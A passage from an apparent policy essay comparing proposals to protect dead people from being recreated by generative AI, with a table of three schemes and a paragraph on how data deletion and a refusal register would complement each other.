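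| *A Right to Be Left Dead* | Yes, if the state runs a register | Yes, for 20 years | No, apart from account deletion | Some | The heirs |
| *Postmortem Privacy* | Not easily | Yes | Yes | Yes | A representative, relatives or a court-appointed steward |
| Hutiri and colleagues' register | Yes | Users of generators that take part | Yes, if the system can identify them | Yes, in detail | Undecided |

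Deletion and a register would work well together, because they deal with different people. Deletion keeps a company from building a chatbot out of the teacher's private messages. With a register, a filmmaker who may have lawful access to every recording the singer made can find out that she said no. Neither would stop the person who posted the fake confessions, so the widow would still need a right she could enforce and a site that responds to her complaint.
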